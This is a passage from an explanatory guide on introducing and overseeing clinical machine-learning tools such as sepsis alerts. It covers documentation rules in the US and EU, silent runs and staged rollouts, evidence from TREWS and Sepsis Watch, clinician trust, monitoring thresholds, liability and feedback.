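| NPV 0.988 | About 1 in 87 patients without an alarm still develops sepsis. If you suspect sepsis, act on your suspicion. |
| Missing laboratory values imputed with the median | If there is no recent blood count, the tool assumes a typical one and may miss a sick patient. Check the time of the last result. |
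| Performance may degrade under distribution shift | Tested on this hospital's patients in March. Report odd alarms to the named contact, especially after a change in laboratory equipment. |

The clinician's version is longer, so the first screen should show only the intended patients, the share of alarms that are correct, the action to take, and the most dangerous misuse. Everything else can go behind a link.

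A developer can write the left column alone but needs help with the right one, which requires deciding that an alarm calls for an examination and knowing that nurses might mistake a missing blood count for a normal one. The figures also need a clear unit. They count each patient once, but a tool that recalculates its score every hour may raise several alarms for the same patient, so the share of correct alarms could be quite different.

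### American rules on source attributes

The United States began requiring something like these documents in 2025 and is about to stop. In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies electronic record software, finalised a rule requiring developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they supplied with it. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and validation, and the plan for maintaining it.

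Developers didn't have to include predictive tools, but those who did had to give users this information, as the law firm Mintz explains in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They could show it directly or behind a link, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that it had to be in plain language. Officials call these the "AI model card" requirements, although the list differs from Google's Model Card.

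In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove the model cards. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision, including the one on decision support. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule eliminates both the source attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks.

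The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, gives the rule's main effective date as 28 December 2026. Until then, the 31 attributes remain required.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the agency gave three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and safety falls under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some objected that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety.

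The objection seems right. If clinicians don't open a card with 31 entries, that is a good reason to give them something shorter, but a purchasing committee may still need the information. The government's estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, so it doesn't measure what the cards cost.

The appeal to the discrimination rule is also awkward, because ONC had presented the source attributes in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) as information that would help clinicians comply with that rule. It had encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

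American hospitals can still ask for the information after 28 December, but they will have to write the requirement into their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 attributes at purchase and again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to take what the vendor offers.

In its 2026 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA advises developers to describe a tool's intended users and patients, inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language. These descriptions help the tool meet the condition that clinicians can independently review its recommendations. A tool that fails the condition isn't illegal, but it counts as a device, and its developer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. The guidance therefore gives developers a reason to document their tools but doesn't require all of them to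 do so.

### Does the EU's AI Act require explanations?

People often claim that the European Union's AI Act requires every clinical system to explain its reasoning. The relevant articles are narrower than that.

| Article | Who must do what | Start date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear instructions | 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices |
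| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | The same |
| 86 | Organisations using certain high-risk systems must explain decisions to the people affected, on request | 2 August 2026 |

The first two articles apply only to high-risk systems. Much decision-support software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before it goes on sale.

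The instructions under Article 13 must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its training data and its performance for particular groups of patients. This is close to what the Dutch clinicians asked for. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article allows for systems without that ability.

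Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. A SHAP chart might help with some of this, but the article does not require one. There is evidence that explanations can make people follow wrong advice, so a chart could even work against the requirement on automation bias.

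Only Article 86 creates a right to an explanation, and that right belongs to the patient. It applies when a decision significantly affects a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The hospital must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to describe the model's internal calculation.

The right also covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare services, but not diagnosis or treatment in general. A patient who waited for hours because a triage tool gave them low priority could ask for an explanation, but this article generally wouldn't give that right to a patient whose doctor followed a sepsis alert on a ward.

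The claim has some basis, because Article 13 sets a goal and leaves the method open. A regulator could decide that clinicians can't interpret a particular score properly without an explanation. That judgement would cover only one system, and clear instructions and performance figures might be enough for others.

The dates in the table may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. A separate proposal in December 2025 would stop Articles 13 and 14 from applying directly to medical devices. Developers and hospitals should check the current text of the Act before planning around these dates.

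### Has documentation changed how clinicians use tools?

There is no good evidence yet that any of these documents changes what clinicians do. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 Model Cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that the cards had a moderate effect on downloads. Downloads reflect developers' interest in a model, which has little to do with whether a nurse uses a sepsis alert on the right patients.

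*Accelerating health system innovation* reports that Duke creates Model Facts sheets for its own machine-learning projects, but doesn't measure their effect. Sendak and colleagues said in 2020 that the Model Facts label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Six years later, Mingels still describes it as not thoroughly tested, and cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which people did not understand the label or its table of performance figures.

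The best reason to hope that labels on machine-learning tools would help clinicians comes from medicines. Researchers have tested "Drug Facts" boxes, which list a drug's benefits and harms, in several randomised trials, and the results led the US Congress to recommend that the FDA consider the boxes. But the boxes are for patients deciding whether to take a drug, who usually have time to read. A clinician responding to an alarm has much less time, and may be using the tool because the hospital installed it.

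A hospital can easily test whether clinicians understand its label. It could let ten clinicians read the label for one minute, take it away, and ask them how many of every ten alarms are correct, what to do when one appears, and which patients the tool is not for. If most of them can't answer, the hospital should rewrite the label before the tool goes live. Even if they can, it still has to check the records for use on the wrong patients or for the wrong purpose, because a doctor may know that a score isn't meant for allocating beds and still use it that way when only one bed is left.

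## Trying the tool in live care and keeping it under review

Some faults appear only when a tool runs on a real ward. Blood results may reach it late, or a doctor may use its score for something the label forbids. Hospitals can limit the harm by introducing a tool in steps and deciding beforehand what would make them stop. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages, from building a model on past records to watching it after launch. The table covers the part in a working hospital, using the invented deterioration tool, which may raise 42 alerts a week on six wards.

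| Step | What happens | What developers and clinicians agree on first | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The tool scores current patients, but ward staff don't see the results | The outcome, the length of the run, and what to do if the tool finds a danger that staff missed | It catches too few events, raises too many alerts or often lacks its inputs |
| Supervised trial | The nurse responds to alerts on two wards, and a senior doctor reviews each case | What counts as harm, and how to record reasons for overriding an alert | An alert contributes to serious harm, or examinations take far longer than 15 minutes |
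| Wider use | The other wards join one at a time, in random order | Training, night cover, and who fixes faults | A new ward does clearly worse than the trial wards |
| Monitoring | A named person checks the results every four weeks | The figures that trigger an investigation or a pause | The results fall below the agreed figure |

### The silent run

A silent run, also called shadow mode, tests the live supply of data as well as the model. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, in which a blockage makes a baby's kidney swell with urine. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run, no better than chance. The team found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After the team corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-run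 patients. The independent sets matter because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it does well on one group of patients has in effect trained it on that group.

The paper on antiarrhythmic drugs lists several things to record besides accuracy: missing data, delays, results for subgroups of patients, and how often the tool is used on patients it wasn't built for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by a metal implant. In the United States, an ethics board has to decide at this stage whether the tool counts as a medical device.

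During a silent run, staff don't see the tool's outputs, so they can't act on them when the tool is right and they are wrong. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS evaluation of a chest X-ray tool, the researchers hid the tool's outputs from radiologists and reviewed them afterwards. Such a review could find a tumour that a radiologist had missed weeks earlier. Before the run, the team should decide who will look at these cases, how soon, and who will contact the patient. A weekly review by a doctor outside the ward seems a reasonable compromise for cancer, but it would come too late to help with sepsis, which is a good reason to keep the silent run short.

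### A small trial with real users

A silent run can't show how clinicians respond to an alert, so a few of them next have to use the tool on patients under supervision. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting this kind of study. Vasey and colleagues published it in May 2022, after two rounds of voting and a consensus meeting. The participants were 151 experts from 18 countries and 20 stakeholder groups, according to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025). The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that suit almost any clinical study, such as stating the objectives and the conflicts of interest.

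The AI-specific items deal largely with matters that accuracy studies leave out.

| Subject | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited the clinicians, who these were, what training they had, how usable they found the tool and how their performance changed with practice |
| Workflow | When in the patient's care clinicians used the tool, who made the final decision, how often they used it as intended and what else changed in their work |
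| Agreement | How often users followed the tool, why they departed from it and whether it changed their minds |
| Errors | How the team defined and found malfunctions, how often these occurred, their causes, whether anyone could correct them, and any harm or risk to patients |
| Changes | What the developers altered during the study, when and why, and whether results changed afterwards |

Like TRIPOD+AI, the guideline covers only how researchers report a study. It also doesn't replace a larger trial. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* distinguishes it from SPIRIT-AI, which covers the plan for a trial of an AI system, and CONSORT-AI, which covers the report of the results.

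A small trial can reveal common problems but provides little information about rare ones. If the deterioration tool raises alerts evenly across the six wards, two wards will produce about 84 alerts in six weeks. Even if none of them leads to harm, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate of harm is about 3.5%, or one alert in 28. Developers and clinicians can therefore add more wards after a trial without harm, but they should keep counting harmful alerts because the trial does not prove that the tool is safe.

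### Has DECIDE-AI improved reporting?

Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of tools for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, against the DECIDE-AI guideline. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of the generic items but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, and none cited the guideline.

Nine of the 19 studies appeared before the guideline did, so the low scores count less against it than they seem to. But the nine that appeared after May 2022 were hardly better. They averaged 8.4 of 28 possible points on the AI-specific items, compared with 8.2 for the earlier nine, and the highest-scoring study dates from 2020. Some of the later researchers had probably finished their work before they could have read the guideline. The reviewers also took patients' informed consent as the sign of an early clinical evaluation, so they may have included studies in which no clinician used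 the tool and which therefore had no users to describe.

Researchers have also used DECIDE-AI to assess other people's work. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* applied it to respiratory-failure tools and found six eligible studies among 5,987 search results. There is little evidence so far that the guideline has changed how teams run their trials, but it is a useful list of what to record from the first day.

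### Sepsis Watch at Duke

At Duke University Hospital, developers trained Sepsis Watch on 42,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would develop sepsis within four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that clinicians, managers and data scientists designed the workflow for using the tool while the developers were still building the model. Rapid response nurses monitored a list of emergency patients on a web page and phoned the doctor about those who needed attention.

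Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) reported on the launch in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* summarises the six-month pilot, in which the system was available 99.34% of the time, with about 29 hours of downtime. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, few enough for a nurse to telephone about.

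The summary also says that treatment improved, but the figures it gives are from before the launch, when 62% of patients received antibiotics on time and 90% had blood cultures on time. As of January 2024, Boussina and colleagues knew of no published results on whether Sepsis Watch had helped patients. Valan and colleagues have since tested the model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Their study tested the predictions but not the nurses' telephone calls, which Summa Health would have to organise for itself.

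Sending alerts through a nurse lets one trained person handle the false alarms and check on the patient before disturbing a doctor. But it costs a salary, and the nurse has to defend a score to a doctor who hasn't seen it. The San Diego team also chose nurses, partly because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and could miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. Its nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts a month each, so the burden on each was small.

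### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins researchers built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from five years of records at three hospitals. Its alerts appear in the patient's record, where a doctor confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until there is more information.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes the introduction of TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. The team first checked that the alerts worked and found clinicians who would champion the tool. They launched it in the emergency department in November 2017, spent four months refining the model and the workflow, and then extended the tool to all inpatient units.

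Adoption of TREWS was unusually high. Over two years at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three. Henry and colleagues say that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. The 89% includes evaluations that dismissed the alert, so it does not measure agreement. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

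The researchers also interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses. None of them fully understood the machine learning, and some wrongly thought TREWS checked measurements against fixed limits. The screen marked the most important factors with stars, but users had little time to explore such features. They still trusted the tool, because they had watched it work, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they had read about its validation. They could also question the developers and adjust how readily the tool sent alerts.

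However, the conditions were favourable to TREWS. The researchers invited only people who had used it for at least six months, which left out anyone who had given up on it. TREWS also replaced an older alert that, according to one doctor, kept prompting for another lactate test even after the doctor had ruled out sepsis.

#### Did it save lives?

Adams and colleagues studied TREWS in more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

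The researchers compared patients whose alerts doctors handled promptly with patients whose alerts they didn't. They didn't randomise patients or hospitals, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If doctors respond faster on quiet shifts, when patients also get better care, the first group would do better even if the alerts had no effect.

| | Prompt response | Late or no response |
|---|---|---|
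| Quiet shifts (12% die) | 400 patients, 48 deaths | 100 patients, 12 deaths |
| Busy shifts (20% die) | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| Total | 600 patients, 88 deaths (14.7%) | 400 patients, 72 deaths (18.0%) |

Mortality is 3.3 percentage points lower in the prompt group even though the alerts had no effect. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were, which helps, but it's much harder to adjust for how busy a doctor was. TREWS may well have saved lives, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

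There is little randomised evidence on sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review, found that only 3 of 11 studies measured what happened in real care. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the control group. The review reports significantly better patient outcomes in two of the three studies. Studies of TREWS and the San Diego tool both found lower mortality, so the randomised trial was apparently the one without a significant improvement. Boussina and colleagues cite an older randomised trial in which another algorithm reduced deaths, but it had only 142 patients.

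*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (October 2026) compares TREWS with the Epic sepsis model and identifies co-design as a major reason for TREWS's better results, while noting that the two also differ in training data, target, setting and institutional support. Moving a tool to another hospital can also undo the benefits of good design. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (2022), Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues tried to bring an earlier Johns Hopkins score to Utrecht and found differences in the patients, the available inputs and the definition of the outcome. Each new hospital therefore needs its own silent run.

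### Alerts that waited for symptoms

Henry and colleagues largely confirm the Zurich researchers' account of a sepsis system that had to hold back its alerts until symptoms appeared. After feedback from clinicians and the hospital's quality and safety team, the developers made the system, TREWS, wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. Henry and colleagues think this "likely contributed" to its acceptance, but they didn't compare it with a version that alerted earlier, so we don't know how clinicians would have responded to one.

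The delay leaves doctors less time to act, but it gives them an alert they can check at the bedside. Suppose an early alert would let doctors start treatment six hours sooner, but they act on only 20% of these alerts. The average gain is 6 × 0.2, or 1.2 hours per patient. If a delayed alert gains only two hours but doctors act on 80%, the average is 1.6 hours, so the delay is worthwhile. If doctors acted on more than about 27% of the early alerts, the early alerts would save more time on average. Even when the delay improves the average, patients whose doctors would have acted on the early alert get treatment four hours later.

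Waiting for organ dysfunction also means some of the damage an early warning might prevent has already begun. But earlier alerts would probably include more false ones, and some patients would receive antibiotics they didn't need. Boussina and colleagues admit that they didn't measure this harm in San Diego.

A hospital doesn't have to accept the delay permanently. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins said they might act before symptoms appeared if a clinical trial supported it, or if they had dismissed alerts for patients who turned out to have sepsis. Developers can collect the second kind of evidence by recording when the score first crosses the threshold, even if the alert waits. After six months, they could show doctors how many of the patients with early crossings turned out to have sepsis. Meanwhile, an early crossing could prompt a nurse to repeat the vital signs in an hour, which requires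 much less trust in the score than starting a drug.

### What moves clinicians' trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to judge 16 imaginary scenarios. The scenarios varied three signals about results (accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five about process (a familiar interface, explainability, team consensus, supervision and personalization). The effect on trust was 0.71 for a familiar interface, 0.64 for team consensus and 0.63 for explainability, but only 0.10 for stated accuracy.

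The process signals made up 80.3% of the total effect. This figure overstates the contrast with results a little, because five of the eight signals were about process and would have made up 62.5% if all eight had mattered equally. Per signal, process had about two and a half times as much effect as results. The size of each effect also depends on how much the scenarios varied that signal. For example, changing accuracy from 85% to 90% should affect trust less than changing it from 60% to 95%.

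Clinicians give different answers when researchers ask them directly. Among the 41 professionals surveyed in Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez's *Towards HCXAI*, clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as reasons for trust. Staff in *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* called accuracy essential. Of the 756 French professionals surveyed in *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 60% said they would adopt a tool if guidelines endorsed it, but only 25% if colleagues had used it successfully. People may not know what influences them, or may prefer to give the respectable answer. But someone rating 16 invented scenarios may also react to cues that would matter less with a real patient.

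Trust of the Spanish kind, based on familiarity with the tool, is warranted only if clinicians also find out what happened to the patients. Clinicians have some reason to discount a stated accuracy figure. The kidney model's 0.90 turned out to be worthless at first in live data, and the Epic sepsis model did much worse in outside tests than its maker had reported. But a familiar interface doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a bad model can sit behind the same screen as a good one. A nurse who has seen 200 alerts without learning which were right is used to the tool but still doesn't know whether it works.

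Agreement among colleagues can be good evidence that a tool works if they reached their views separately. If each of five doctors has a 70% chance of judging a tool correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them simply follow the fifth, their head of department, the chance stays at 70%. Explainability is an even weaker basis for judging a tool, since explanations have often raised trust without helping people reject wrong advice.

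A hospital can use these social routes honestly by sharing good evidence through them. For example, a respected nurse could present the silent-run results at a ward meeting, including the cases the tool missed. If the results later get worse, the same nurse should report that at a ward meeting too.

### Monitoring, and a rule for pausing the tool

The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs, or how hospitals oversee it, after development. It suggests that monitoring is more useful when it is linked to a way of correcting problems, so someone needs the authority to act on what a monitoring dashboard shows.

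Because a prevented event looks like a false alarm in the records, the deterioration tool needs a new definition of a correct alert once it goes live. The team could count an alert as correct if the event happens or if an examining doctor agrees that the patient needed treatment. Suppose one alert in six met this definition during the supervised trial. In four weeks with 168 alerts, the team would then expect 28 correct ones, with a standard deviation of

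$$\sqrt{168\times\tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{5}{6}}\approx 4.8$$

A reasonable rule is to investigate if there are fewer than 19 correct alerts (about two standard deviations below the expected number) and to pause the tool if there are fewer than 14 (about three below). If nothing has changed, chance would trigger an investigation only about once every three or four years. The team should also pause the tool immediately after any serious harm it may have caused, whatever the count.

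This rule counts only alerts. If the tool stops flagging patients with lung disease, the remaining alerts could all be sound, and the rule would not detect the problem. The team therefore also needs to review every unplanned transfer to intensive care that came without an alert, and to track missing inputs and the number of alerts on each ward.

Retraining the tool can introduce new errors. If alerts lead nurses to treat patients in time, the records will show people with worrying signs who never deteriorated. A model retrained on these records could rate those signs as harmless, much as the pneumonia model rated asthma as protective. Developers should mark which patients were treated after an alert, and put each new version through another silent run while the old one stays in use.

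Hospitals should also plan for withdrawing the tool. Some of the clinicians at Johns Hopkins feared that colleagues would defer to a tool and stop assessing patients themselves. If that has happened, switching off the tool could leave the ward worse off than before it was introduced. The hospital should write down which checks will replace the alerts, and practise them occasionally while the tool is still running.

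### Who answers for an error

Suppose a hospital's laboratory switches from reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A seriously ill patient's result that would have been reported as 36 is now reported as 4. The model treats the 4 as a normal value in the old unit and gives no alert. The developer knew which unit the model required, laboratory staff knew about the change, and the doctor could see that the patient looked unwell, but nobody knew all three things.

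Doctors tend to expect to be blamed. The physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted the tool to give them a human contact, and wanted to consult a colleague and document what the two had agreed. They also wanted any audit of the AI to involve someone "more knowledgeable of the literature" than themselves. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 22 professionals were reluctant to rely on AI without clear governance and legal responsibility. Doctors there worried most about diagnosis and liability, and pharmacists about doses and drug interactions.

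The law varies between countries, but a hospital can at least settle before launch who is responsible for what. It makes sense for each party to answer for what it could have known and controlled.

| Party | Answers for | In the lactate case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Faults in the model, undisclosed limits, and checks that the software should make | Did the software reject or flag values in the wrong unit? |
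| Hospital | Choosing and configuring the tool, its data, training, staffing and monitoring | Did the laboratory have to report changes to whoever runs the tool? |
| Clinician | Examining the patient and using the tool for its stated purpose | Did the doctor respond to signs that were visible at the bedside? |

The doctor in this example should not be held responsible for the unit, which the screen may not even have shown. A contract that makes the clinician responsible for every output places that responsibility on the person least able to find such an error. But a doctor who ignored a plainly ill patient because no alert had appeared would still be at fault.

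When a doctor rejects the tool's advice, documenting a colleague's agreement is sensible protection, but it can discourage good decisions. If the tool is right and both doctors are wrong, their shared note makes the error look like accepted practice. So the record should include the tool's advice, what the doctors found at the bedside and why they disagreed with the advice.

### Getting feedback to the developers

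*Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) argues that an explanation should be a two-way exchange, which most current methods don't allow. Communication between clinicians and developers should also go both ways. One doctor at Johns Hopkins said that using a tool meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool", and wanted to know their motivation. The TREWS team attended staff meetings and added a feedback button for questions about the system's behaviour.

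A button for reporting problems with the tool is useful only if someone replies to the reports. Pressing it should automatically save the score, the inputs, the time and the model version, so that a busy nurse needs to write only a sentence. A named person at the hospital can then sort the reports each week. Reports of a wrong unit go to the staff who run the data systems, and reports of a puzzling score go to the developers. Complaints that the alerts are correct but useless go back to the people who signed the requirement. The nurse should hear the outcome every time, even when nothing will change.

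Developers should be careful about using clinicians' responses as training data. When a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert, the dismissal records an opinion, and the patient may still be diagnosed with sepsis the next day. A model trained on dismissals alone would copy the doctors' mistakes. Developers also need the later diagnosis, and they should examine cases where it contradicts the doctor.

They should also talk to staff who have never pressed the button. Some will be satisfied, but others will have stopped reading the alerts.
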